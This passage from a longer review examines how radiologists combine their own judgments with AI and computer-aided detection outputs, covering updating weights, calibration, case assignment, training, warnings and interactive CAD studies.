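The team estimated the weights from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI. They used the reading without the AI as the radiologist's own judgment. A machine-learning model then estimated the probability of each finding, given both the radiologist's probabilities and the AI's. Of three versions of the updating formula, the one that ignored the overlap fitted far better than the two that allowed for it. It gave *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

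The figure of 0.26 is a weight on a likelihood ratio that counts shared evidence twice. Some discount on such a ratio is sensible, so the figure does not mean that radiologists moved a quarter as far as they should have. In the version that fully accounted for the overlap, *b* was 0.53. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight by either estimate, but the size of the shortfall depends on the version.

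The team also sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would change the update, and compared the AI's observed effect with the effect it would have had if the radiologists had updated correctly. Error here is the distance, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict.

| Update if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change with correct updating |
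|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by each group's share, the observed changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the lack of an average benefit. But chance may partly explain the size of the changes. The sorting depends on the radiologist's reading without the AI, and an unusually bad reading would tend to be followed by a better one even if the AI did not help. The losses at intermediate AI probabilities are stronger evidence because the team grouped those cases by the AI's output alone.

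The formula is one of several descriptions of the behaviour, and the team did not preregister this part of the analysis. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested the same kind of formula on 377 Americans who judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then judged again after seeing an AI recommendation in words ("More likely Over 21" or the opposite). Participants changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a confident one, whereas the weighted formula predicts the largest changes for estimates near 50%. Two other rules predicted the answers better. Radiologists who see percentages may well behave differently, but *b* and *d* are best taken as a summary of how the answers changed, not necessarily of how the radiologists reasoned.

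The two errors can partly offset each other. In the example with the shadow, a radiologist with *b* = 0.26 would count the ratio of 3.9 as only 1.4 and end at 59%, which is still too high but much closer to the correct 33% than the 79% reached by giving the AI full weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the general result that where the AI adds little to what the reader already knows, a reader who ignores the overlap does better by trusting the AI less than its accuracy deserves. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help in the first example and do harm in the second, unless they also learned to allow for the shared evidence.

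### Which radiologists benefit

Although the average effect was close to zero, individual radiologists differed. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of them on all 15 findings for which CheXpert gave a probability. With the AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 percentage points and another's rose by 1.3. These changes are moderate compared with errors without the AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a worsening of 8.9.

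Experience did not predict which radiologists gained. Yu and colleagues predicted each radiologist's benefit from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, then split the radiologists into two groups by that prediction. The group with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the other group gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36.

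This seems to conflict with the aneurysm and BI-RADS experiments, in which the least experienced readers followed wrong output most often. But the residents in the aneurysm study also gained the most from true marks, and the overall benefit depends on both effects. Collab-CXR also included only practising radiologists, so its data provide little evidence about residents.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and large benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can exaggerate the link because a radiologist who happens to read some cases badly without the AI looks unskilled, and will probably do better on the next reading whatever the AI contributes.

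The AI's errors mattered more. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, and rose by 16.8 points when the AI was more than 80 points off. Such large AI errors were very rare, and they may have occurred on X-rays that would have confused a radiologist on a second reading anyway. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital may have to test each radiologist with and without the program before deciding who should use it. Because the effects are so small, this test would need a great many cases per radiologist.

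### Confidence and accuracy

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis posted in June and revised that November, found a pattern that Yu and colleagues had not looked for. Martin used all 227 radiologists to test whether those who judge their own accuracy well gain more from the AI. The idea comes from *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), a study Martin also worked on, in which 732 online participants judged ages from photographs. Among participants of equal ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more from AI advice, probably because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to defer.

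In these two studies, "calibration" refers to how closely readers' confidence in their own answers matches their accuracy. Martin turns each slider setting into a yes-or-no answer, counting anything above 50% as "present". Confidence is the probability the radiologist gives to that answer, so a setting of 20% means "absent" with 80% confidence. A radiologist who averages 85% confidence and 90% accuracy over many answers has a gap of five percentage points. A smaller gap means better calibration, whether the radiologist is overconfident or underconfident.

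On this yes-or-no measure, accuracy over the 15 findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Martin then estimated how the gain varied with each trait while holding the other fixed. The gain was 0.69 percentage points larger for radiologists whose unassisted accuracy was one standard deviation lower (p = 0.005), and 0.49 points larger for those whose calibration was one standard deviation better (p = 0.026). With 15 findings per patient, 0.49 points is about one more correct answer for every 14 patients.

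Better calibration was associated with a larger gain only when accuracy was held fixed. On its own, calibration had a coefficient near zero (−0.009). Accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7), but they had less room to improve, which hid any benefit of their calibration. A hospital that gave the program only to its best-calibrated radiologists would therefore not see larger gains. With accuracy held fixed, the estimate for calibration was positive in all three designs, but clearly distinguishable from chance only in the third.

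The measure is also coarse. If a finding is absent in 85% of cases, a radiologist who sets the slider to 15% every time will be 85% confident and 85% accurate, and so will count as perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between patients. Overconfidence on hard cases can also cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. When Martin used a stricter measure, which compares the slider settings with the actual frequency of disease in ten separate ranges, the estimate fell to 0.36 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

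In INFORMS's press release on the photograph study, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), Martin calls calibration a skill that even short interventions can improve. Neither study shows that such training would increase the gains from AI, because both compared people who already differed in calibration instead of assigning it at random. Well-calibrated radiologists may also be more careful or think more clearly about probabilities, and those traits may be what helps them use the AI. Training could teach radiologists to move every slider a little towards the middle, which would shrink the gap without improving their choice of when to defer. Radiologists who knew their own accuracy better also still wouldn't know which of their evidence the AI shares. Martin accordingly describes the coefficients as associations. Testing whether calibration training increases the gains would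 require a trial that assigned the training at random.

### Assigning cases instead of combining judgments

Agarwal and colleagues conclude instead that, if radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital could use the AI's probability to assign each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see that probability. When the probability was close to zero, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who saw it, and when the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its probability.

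The team worked out which airspace opacity cases should go to the AI, to radiologists alone, or to radiologists with the AI. A radiologist's reading cost $10, and a false positive counted half as much as a false negative, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own recommendations. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, the radiologists' share grows to 51%, and in most of those cases they should work without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate assignment reduced errors and saved $4.90 of reading time per patient. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's probability, many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI.

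The team acknowledges that the calculation covers only one finding at a time, which is a serious obstacle in practice. An X-ray with no opacity may still show a fracture or a lung nodule, and a radiologist who has to open the image to look for those saves little time. Suppose an AI could confidently rule out each of 14 findings in 95% of patients. If the findings were unrelated, it could rule out all 14 in only about half of patients. Collab-CXR lists 104 possible findings, and CheXpert covers only a few of them.

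Radiologists may also read differently once they know how the hospital assigns cases, because they can then infer from a missing AI result that the case was difficult for the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave this to future work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a related arrangement, in which clinicians saw only some of an AI's predictions. According to its full title, this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. If missing disease is the worse error, this could be a bad trade-off.

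Letting the AI decide alone also raises a legal objection. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires continuing human oversight, but does not settle who is responsible when a joint decision harms a patient. A hospital that left half of its X-rays to the AI alone would have to provide that oversight in some other way.

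The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who helped the team obtain its data, objects to replacing radiologists even where the AI is better. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, he imagines a program that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%, and says a radiologist will find some of the 5% that the program misses. The Collab-CXR data support this, since a formula that combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. But radiologists need not see the AI's probability for both judgments to be used. They could enter their own probability first, and software could then combine the two, allowing for the evidence they share. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might then adjust their entries to get the result they want, though nobody has yet measured this reaction in this setting.

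The proposal is also based on radiologists who were new to the program. They had 50 examples to learn from, and the experiment could not show whether they would improve with months of use and feedback. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better program would change how cases should be divided. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a weak AI harms readers who double-count, a stronger one helps them, and a very strong one does better alone. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that showing radiologists an accurate probability will make them more accurate, but a hospital would have to measure the best division of cases for its own program and radiologists.

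## Teaching readers the software's strengths and limits

After an experiment showed how many correct computer marks readers reject on chest X-rays, researchers tested whether feedback helps readers use the marks. Bartjan de Hoop led the earlier experiment, which was published in 2010 and reprinted in De Boo's *Advances in digital chest radiography* (2012). Two radiologists and four residents looked for lung cancer on X-rays of 111 people from a Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Of these people, 46 had cancer, with 49 tumours in total.

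The readers judged each X-ray alone and then with the marks of a commercial program, OnGuard 5.0. The program found 61% of the cancers, about as many as the radiologists found alone (63%) and more than the residents did (49%). It also made 2.4 false marks per X-ray. Counting each reader separately, the program marked 59 cancers that the reader had missed. The readers rejected 47 of these marks (80%), with the radiologists rejecting 11 of 12 and the residents 36 of 47.

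The readers did use the software's output. They accepted 12 true marks and 54 false ones, and they withdrew 117 of their own findings where the software had left no mark. Of those 117 findings, 106 were false alarms and 11 were cancers, so the readers lost almost as many cancers to missing marks as they gained from true ones.

Accepting more marks indiscriminately would have been a poor remedy. The six readers saw roughly 1,600 false marks between them, so accepting every mark would have added the other 47 correct findings and about 1,500 false ones. That is more than 30 false findings for each added cancer, in a group where four in ten people had the disease. The readers needed to get better at telling true marks from false ones. They could already do this to some extent, accepting 20% of the true marks on missed cancers and only about 3% of the false marks. De Hoop's team thought training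 might help, because the readers had seen just five examples beforehand and none used the software routinely, but acknowledged that nobody knew how much training it would take.

### Case-by-case feedback

Some of the same researchers then tested training directly in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012). Five residents and a radiologist with more than 15 years' experience read 140 chest X-rays in four sets of 35. In each set, according to CT scans, 14 X-rays showed a single nodule (a small, roundish spot that may be cancer) and 21 showed none. The readers viewed each X-ray first without software and then with marks from another program, IQQA-Chest, which found 32 of the 56 nodules (57%, though the paper's abstract gives 59%) and made 1.9 false marks per image.

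After each set, a researcher reviewed every case with the reader, discussing where the nodule was, which marks were true or false, and how the reader had responded to them. Radiologists rarely get such complete feedback at work, because most patients with a clear chest X-ray do not have a CT scan soon afterwards.

| All six readers | First two sets | Last two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks rejected | 16 | 16 |
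| False marks accepted | 10 | 6 |
| Sensitivity without and with the software | 65%, 66% | 70%, 70% |
| Specificity without and with the software | 79%, 80% | 74%, 77% |
| AUC without and with the software | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.84 |

The readers rejected as many correct marks after the extra feedback as before it. They accepted fewer false marks, but a split at least as uneven as ten and six would occur by chance nearly half the time. (One resident seems to have accepted ten of the 16. The paper labels its counts for each reader as rejected correct marks, but they add up to the totals for accepted false ones.)

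The readers' AUC rose by 0.06 both with and without the software, so the software's contribution stayed at 0.02. If the readers learned anything, they got better at reading this kind of X-ray rather than at using the marks. The improvement was not statistically significant, and the study had no group without feedback, so practice alone could explain it.

The six readers rejected 32 (17%) of the 192 correct marks they saw. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% in de Hoop's experiment, because the 192 include marks on nodules that the readers had already found. The gain in sensitivity allows a rough estimate for the missed nodules. Findings that readers added after seeing the marks alone raised sensitivity from 65% to 69% in the first two sets and from 70% to 71% in the last two, or by about eight nodules in all. If all 32 rejected marks were on nodules that the reader had missed,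 the readers rejected about 32 of 40 such marks, which is also 80%.

### Why faint nodules are hard to learn

Two people who did not take part in the readings graded how visible each nodule was on the X-ray. The totals in the table's last column are the number of nodules the software marked multiplied by six, because six readers saw each mark.

| Visibility | Nodules | Share the software marked | Correct marks that readers rejected |
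|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 100% | none of 102 |
| Moderate | 13 | 54% | 7 of 42 |
| Low | 17 | 44% | 16 of about 40 |
| Very low | 9 | 22% | 9 of 12 |

Part of this pattern arises because readers probably found most of the highly visible nodules without help. But visibility also affects how useful a mark is. A reader who has overlooked an obvious nodule will recognise it once it is marked, whereas a faint nodule could still be normal anatomy, and the mark doesn't help the reader decide. De Hoop's results fit this account. The software raised the residents' sensitivity from 75% to 84% for the more conspicuous cancers, which at least three of the six readers had found unaided.

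The feedback also gave readers very little to learn from. Each reader rejected about five correct marks during the experiment, and so had discussed about four of them before starting the last set. By then, that reader had seen roughly 200 false marks. Four examples, most of them faint, are hardly enough to learn to tell a faint nodule from a harmless shadow.

The comparison would also have made any effect harder to detect, because the second set counts as "before" even though the readers had already received one round of feedback when they began it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that three rounds of feedback do not produce a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a modest one. De Boo and colleagues also point out that their readers knew they were looking for nodules and were unusually alert. In routine work, more of the missed nodules may be simple oversights.

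### A day, a month or two years

One day of training had a much larger effect in CT colonography, in which radiologists search CT scans of the colon for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Taylor, Burling and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-aided detection for CT colonography*, had six inexperienced radiologists read 20 scans with CAD before and after a one-day course. Sensitivity rose by 18 percentage points, or about ten more polyps per reader, but the median number of false findings also rose, from 2.5 to 5.5, and the median reading time from 9.3 to 17.1 minutes.

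The radiologists had probably learned little about the software. An earlier conference report, *Reader Performance Using CT Colonography Computer-assisted Reader Software* (Taylor, Burling and colleagues, 2005), describes the course as five short lectures and five hours of practice in CT colonography, in which the radiologists had no previous training. They probably learned what polyps look like and searched for longer, which might have helped them just as much without CAD. Neither report compares the gain with that of readers working without the software. Several of the researchers worked for the software's manufacturer or were consultants to it.

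The radiologists still made poor use of the marks after the course. They found about 44% of the 55 polyps, while the software alone marked about 66%, so they must have passed over at least a third of its correct marks. Some of these polyps were very small, and the radiologists may not have thought them worth reporting. But they found only 74% of the polyps that were 10 mm or larger, compared with 89% for the software.

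De Boo and colleagues suggest that people learn to use CAD faster for well-defined lesions such as polyps than for faint ones on X-rays. This is plausible, but the training differed because the colonography course also taught beginners how to read the scans, while the chest X-ray feedback was meant to improve how readers used the marks. Readers sometimes reject well-defined lesions too. AuntMinnie reported in 2008 that radiographers, the staff who usually take the images, had rejected three marked polyps of at least 1 cm. David Burling, who worked on both studies, asked whether CAD needed training packages of its own. According to Health Imaging's *Utilization training improves CAD effectiveness* (2008), a Japanese mammography team concluded that year that readers need both enough skill in reading the images and an understanding of what the software can and cannot do.

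For mammography, De Boo and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which sensitivity, specificity and AUC all improved after four weeks of training with CAD, though the training may simply have made people better at reading mammograms. They also cite a 2007 estimate, which nobody had tested systematically, that radiologists need about two years to learn to use CAD fully. Even two years of ordinary use may not be enough, because marks on missed cancers are rare in screening and readers seldom learn which marks those were.

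### Do readers notice how accurate a program is?

Readers might also learn how accurate a program is from its output, without instruction. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested how an AI's accuracy affects 20 chest radiologists and ten residents. All 30 first read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then split the readers into two groups of equal accuracy. One group read the same X-rays again with a more accurate AI and the other with a less accurate one, and the readers did not know that there were two AIs.

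Readers who used the more accurate AI changed their first reading to follow its suggestion in 67% of cases (224 of 334), compared with 59% (229 of 386) for those who used the less accurate one. The first group's AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82, while the second group's stayed at 0.75. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* reports that the more accurate AI raised sensitivity from 53% to 63% and specificity from 88% to 94%.

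Chang Min Park, one of the researchers, told RSNA that the difference reflects trust, and that people are more open to influence from an AI that performs well. But a reader who checks each suggestion against the image, with no opinion of the program as a whole, would also accept more suggestions from a more accurate program, because more of them point to something that looks like cancer. To show that trust had grown, the researchers would need to compare how often the two groups accepted equally good suggestions, such as correct marks on the same cancers.

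The difference of eight percentage points is also less certain than one would expect from 720 cases, because each reader contributed many of them. It is small compared with the difference in usefulness. The less accurate AI did not improve the readers' AUC, yet they still followed it more than half the time. Readers' experience and attitudes to AI did not predict their accuracy with its help, so the researchers could not identify a type of reader who handled the suggestions better.

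### Tutorials and warnings

A hospital can also tell readers directly what a program does well and badly. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment with 20 radiologists, three of them residents, and an AI that marks lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are malignant. Everyone received a tutorial based on three scans, which showed obvious cancers, false marks and missed nodules. Half also answered four questions about the AI and received feedback on their answers.

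After the tutorials, the radiologists' average score on an 11-question test of what the AI could and could not do rose from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the two versions of the tutorial. Scores did not improve further after the radiologists had used the AI on seven more scans, so the short tutorial taught them more about its limits than using it did.

It is less clear whether this knowledge affected their decisions. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. Seven of those 12 changes corrected a wrong recommendation, and one made a correct recommendation wrong. The two versions of the tutorial led to similar numbers of changes. But every radiologist received a tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether a tutorial is better than none. It was also so small that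 it could detect only a large difference between the versions.

Half of the radiologists also saw a list of characteristics for each nodule, such as its size and the shape of its margin, which they believed came from the AI. Their trust in the AI fell as they used it (p = 0.02), while the others' trust did not change significantly. Some had noticed that the AI gave different estimates for nodules with similar characteristics. Two radiologists had actually written the lists, which had no connection with the AI's calculations, so the mismatch was weak evidence that the AI was inconsistent. Still, the result suggests that radiologists can revise their trust after only a few cases if they see something they can check.

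Three laboratory experiments, each with 40 people without medical training, tested simpler instructions. The participants learned to recognise a few masses that the experimenters had pasted into normal mammograms, then searched for them while red boxes marked possible locations. The box was in the right place for 60% of the cancers and in the wrong place for 20%, and the other 20% had no box. In each experiment, half of the participants read about the benefits of the marks and the other half read a warning about their risks.

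A mild warning that people could miss a cancer by using the marks incorrectly made no difference. In the second experiment, one group was warned that the marks were often wrong and told to ignore them, while the other group was told to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place (p = 0.04), made fewer false alarms in response to false marks (p = 0.03), and found correctly marked cancers about as often as the other group. The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancer in 10% of the images instead of 50%. The warned group again made fewer false alarms (p = 0.005) but did not miss significantly fewer cancers.

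These results are only moderately encouraging. There was no group without a message, so the difference could mean that the warning reduced over-reliance or that the encouragement increased it. The warning also did not help participants find cancers in images without any marks, and missing such cancers was a serious problem in the Nottingham experiment. This is unsurprising, since telling people to ignore the marks doesn't tell them what to do when there are none. Participants in the second experiment averaged less than two seconds per image, so radiologists with an established way of searching may well respond differently.

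The instruction is also an odd one for a hospital to give, because anyone who followed it completely would get no benefit from the software. The warned participants kept the benefit of correct marks only because they could not fully ignore them. A warning that made radiologists only somewhat more sceptical might work in the same way, but it would have the wrong effect on readers like de Hoop's, who already rejected most of the correct marks on cancers they had missed.

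### Average accuracy and particular errors

A general warning or an overall error rate can make readers stricter, but neither helps them decide which marks to accept. In Lee and See's terms, either can improve the calibration of their trust but not its resolution. To improve resolution, readers need to know which kinds of lesion the program tends to miss and what it tends to mistake for disease.

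*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) collects examples of this kind from a commercial AI in Wales. A radiologist who reviewed the AI's false marks found that it had marked several normal structures as nodules, including nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. It also wrongly reported fluid around the lung on an underexposed X-ray. Heart-monitor leads and the wires left after chest surgery did not seem to cause errors. A reader who knows these patterns can dismiss a mark on a nipple without becoming stricter about other marks.

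The collection also includes cancers that the AI marked on X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. Several were at the top of the lungs or near the hila, where the large airways and vessels enter. Overlapping structures make cancers hard to see in these places, so readers might do well to take marks there more seriously. But the cases do not show how often a mark near a hilum is right, because Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues chose them for their teaching value, and nobody tested whether readers improved after studying them.

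Simple rules drawn from such examples can also mislead. In one case, the AI marked a suspected nodule behind a man's shoulder blade and ribs on an X-ray that had been reported as normal. The nodule was lung cancer, and it was easier to see on another X-ray six months later, when the shoulder blade was out of the way. A reader who had learned to dismiss marks on shoulder blades would have rejected this one. The examples are more useful if readers learn from them what a shoulder-blade shadow looks like, so they can tell when something else is there.

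Readers can learn about false marks fairly quickly from their own work, because false marks are common and many have an obvious cause. But if a program misses one cancer in every 2,000 examinations, as in the earlier example, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter only two or three of its misses annually. That averages less than one a year for each type of finding (masses, calcifications and distortions). Even with perfect feedback, no radiologist could learn from so few cases which kinds of cancer the program tends to miss.

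### Teaching residents

Residents have more time for training than other radiologists, but several recent studies of residents and AI do not address how to use the software. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents and from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior ones. The smaller gain among consultants could be due to chance. These figures measure how well residents read with the AI's help, not what they learned from it.

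AI can also help to teach the disease itself. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), one group of trainees used an AI to learn to recognise cleft lip and palate in fetuses, and another learned in the traditional way. In four examinations on the same 200 cases, the AI group's sensitivity was between 68% and 72%, and the other group's was between 55% and 63%. Such teaching may also improve reliance indirectly if knowing the disease better makes a mark easier to judge, as the colonography course suggests, but the experiment did not test this.

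Whether residents learn from an AI may depend on why they follow it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were fairly evenly divided between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more. Residents can learn from looking again at a finding they overlooked, but if they become more confident only because the AI agrees, they learn nothing about the image and may be just as reassured when the AI is wrong.

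*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends simulation exercises and sessions in which senior residents present errors to junior ones. Such sessions could collect many examples of a program's rare misses, which a resident would otherwise take years to encounter. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues propose a "sandbox", a practice period in which staff can study the AI's errors before relying on it for patients.

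### Feedback from the hospital's own cases

Local audits could provide examples for this teaching. According to Yeager, Nishikawa recommended in 2012 that facilities check whether the software had marked the cancers they missed, and he was almost certain they would find marks that radiologists had ignored. He also thought training courses might help some radiologists, but noted that experts disagreed even on how to teach ordinary mammogram reading.

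An audit of missed cancers alone would show radiologists the correct marks they should have accepted, but not the many false marks they rightly dismissed or the cancers they found that the software left unmarked. Radiologists who saw only the missed cancers would probably start to accept more marks. That might help those who reject nearly every mark, but it would harm those who already follow the software too readily.

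Pesapane suggests a broader record in which radiologists write one line each time they overrule the AI or change their own reading because of it. After a year, the record should show where the software fails in that department. It would include false marks and cancers the software missed only if the reader noticed a disagreement, so it would leave out cancers that both overlooked. It might also leave out cases in which the reader dropped a suspicion before recording it because the software had not marked the area. The entries would not show whether the reader or the software was right, so the hospital would have to link them to later biopsies and screening results.

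The number of cases also matters. At one miss per 2,000 examinations, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would have 25 misses a year to learn from. That is enough to show a marked weakness in detecting one type of lesion within a few years, while one radiologist's two or three cases would be too few. Pesapane and Nishikawa propose these ideas but do not report trials of whether they improve readers' decisions. The hospital would have to start collecting cases again after a software update or a change of threshold.

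## Showing scores and reasons with the marks

Radiologists can learn from an audit which kinds of mark tend to be right, but not whether a particular mark is. During the reading, the software can show information about each mark, such as a score for how suspicious the area is or a reason for marking it. Jorritsma and colleagues recommended showing both. Scores and reasons help only if readers use them to tell true marks from false ones, rather than simply accepting more of both.

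### Marks on request

Researchers in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, built a mammography workstation that initially hides its marks, a design known as interactive CAD. The radiologist searches the image as usual and clicks on any place that looks suspicious. If the software has a finding there, its outline and score appear; otherwise, nothing does. In ordinary second-reader use, radiologists are not supposed to drop a finding because the software did not mark it. With interactive CAD, they can count the software's result for or against a finding.

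*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared interactive CAD with ordinary marks. Nine certified screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with each system. Eighty of the women had cancer, including 17 whose cancer the original screening had missed. In the session with ordinary marks, the readers recorded their findings before and after the marks appeared, so the team also had an unaided reading.

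The team measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. This share was 0.57 unaided and did not change with ordinary marks, but it rose to 0.62 with interactive CAD (p = 0.009). With interactive CAD, readers located about four more of the 80 cancers at the same rate of false recalls, so they had become better at choosing whom to recall, not just more willing to do so.

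It is less clear which feature of the system helped. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the ordinary marks were outlines without scores, so the two systems differed in both whether they hid the marks and whether they scored them. Hupse's team thought both mattered, because readers saw fewer false marks and looked more carefully when a score disagreed with their own impression. Health Imaging's *Asking for help* adds that the benefit varied widely and was small or absent for more experienced readers, who already did better unaided.

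### What a query hides

A false mark stays hidden if the reader doesn't find that spot suspicious enough to click on, so readers who click more freely see more false marks. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) tested an earlier version with nine readers and 120 mammograms, 40 of which showed a cancer that the original screening had missed. ImageChecker produced 546 false findings and 41 true ones on these images. The average reader left half of the false findings unopened, but one reader opened only 176 of the 587 findings and another opened 500.

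The team had also set a lower threshold than usual, which allowed two false findings per image instead of about 0.5. Readers who opened half of them saw about one per image, twice as many as with ordinary marks. But the readers were already considering all of those places, so the false findings did not interrupt their search elsewhere.

However, interactive CAD cannot help with a cancer that the reader never looks at, because the reader never clicks there. The average reader neither opened nor reported five of the 41 true findings (12%). Samulski and colleagues took this as a sign that oversights are uncommon and that readers see but misjudge most of the cancers they miss.

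*Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns in an Interactive CAD* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion from seven readers' clicks, but its figures are less clear-cut. The readers clicked on 81% of the cancers but detected only 46% at a cut-off that gave a 10% false-positive rate, so they had inspected most of the cancers they missed. However, they reported 69% of the cancers with at least some suspicion. If only the other 31% count as missed, most of the misses could have been oversights, because up to 19% of all the cancers were both unreported and never clicked on. A reader may also have seen a lesion and thought it too harmless to click on.

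Samulski and colleagues suggest showing the most suspicious unopened findings once the reading is complete. *Combining AI with Radiologists* (Kluge, 2020) describes another compromise, showing the highest-confidence marks immediately and the rest only on request. Either would restore some protection against oversights but also bring back some of the unwanted false marks.

### When the score carries no information

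In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tracked people's eye movements as they used interactive CAD. In each of two experiments, just over 40 people without medical training searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications, which appeared in 40% of the images. The software had a mark for 90% of the clusters and two false marks per image.

The first experiment compared searching with and without the software. Using the query, participants opened only about 5% of the false marks, but they also opened fewer than half of the true ones. They found no more clusters with the software (66%) than without it (67%), and their gaze covered about 65% of the image either way. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that the artificial images lacked the anatomy radiologists use to decide where to look, and so where to click.

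Across both experiments, participants accepted 87% of the true marks they opened and 68% of the false ones. They were more likely to accept a mark with a higher score, whether it was true or false. Relying on the scores was a mistake, because they could not help participants tell true marks from false ones. The researchers had based each true mark's score on how easily people had found that cluster in an earlier experiment, and had then assigned scores from the same distribution to the false marks at random.

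In the second experiment, some images also came with an overall score from 1 to 10. This score was informative, since a cluster was present in 28 of the 34 images with a score of 10 but in only one of the seven with a score of 1. Yet when participants opened a mark, their decision depended mainly on the mark's own score, which was unrelated to whether the mark was true, and hardly at all on the image score. They had little way of knowing which score was useful, because both looked like measures of suspicion.

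The image score still affected how they searched. They spent longer on images with high scores. When the score was above 7, they made over a third more false reports but did not find significantly more clusters.

The participants also clicked on about 100 places where the software had no mark, and they reported a cluster at only about 3% of these. Du-Crow and colleagues think the participants took the lack of a mark as reassurance. This is sensible if the software rarely misses anything, but ImageChecker had no finding on seven of the 40 cancers in the Nijmegen test. A radiologist who clicks on one of those cancers gets what looks like a negative result for that exact spot, which may be more persuasive than simply seeing no mark there.

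### Changing the words

Experiments with written messages support this concern. In *The message matters*, Francesca Patterson and Melina Kunar showed mammograms with a recommendation beside the image instead of a mark on it. Four groups of 36 to 39 people without medical training each judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. Two groups saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, and the other two saw one with every image. The messages were either definite ("Cancer Present", "Cancer Absent") or cautious ("Cancer Likely", "Cancer Not Likely").

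All groups made more false alarms when the message suggested cancer. Participants missed more cancers overall when every image had a message. The gap in misses between cancers the software had flagged and those it had not was also larger, which suggests that an explicit all-clear misleads people more than no message does.

The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspect images, and nothing on the others, missed the fewest cancers. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics. The advantage may be partly due to chance, because the most similar group, which saw "Cancer Likely" on suspect images only, missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. The researchers could not explain this result. Every group saw messages, so the experiment does not show whether any of the four versions is better than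 showing no message.

Both "present" and "likely" overstated the chance of cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so 18% of flagged images showed cancer. Participants knew only that the messages were sometimes wrong. The cautious wording was closer to the truth, but it did not reduce false alarms. A phrase such as "about one in five images with this message shows cancer" would have been more informative, though the experiment did not test one.

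### Pointing to a region

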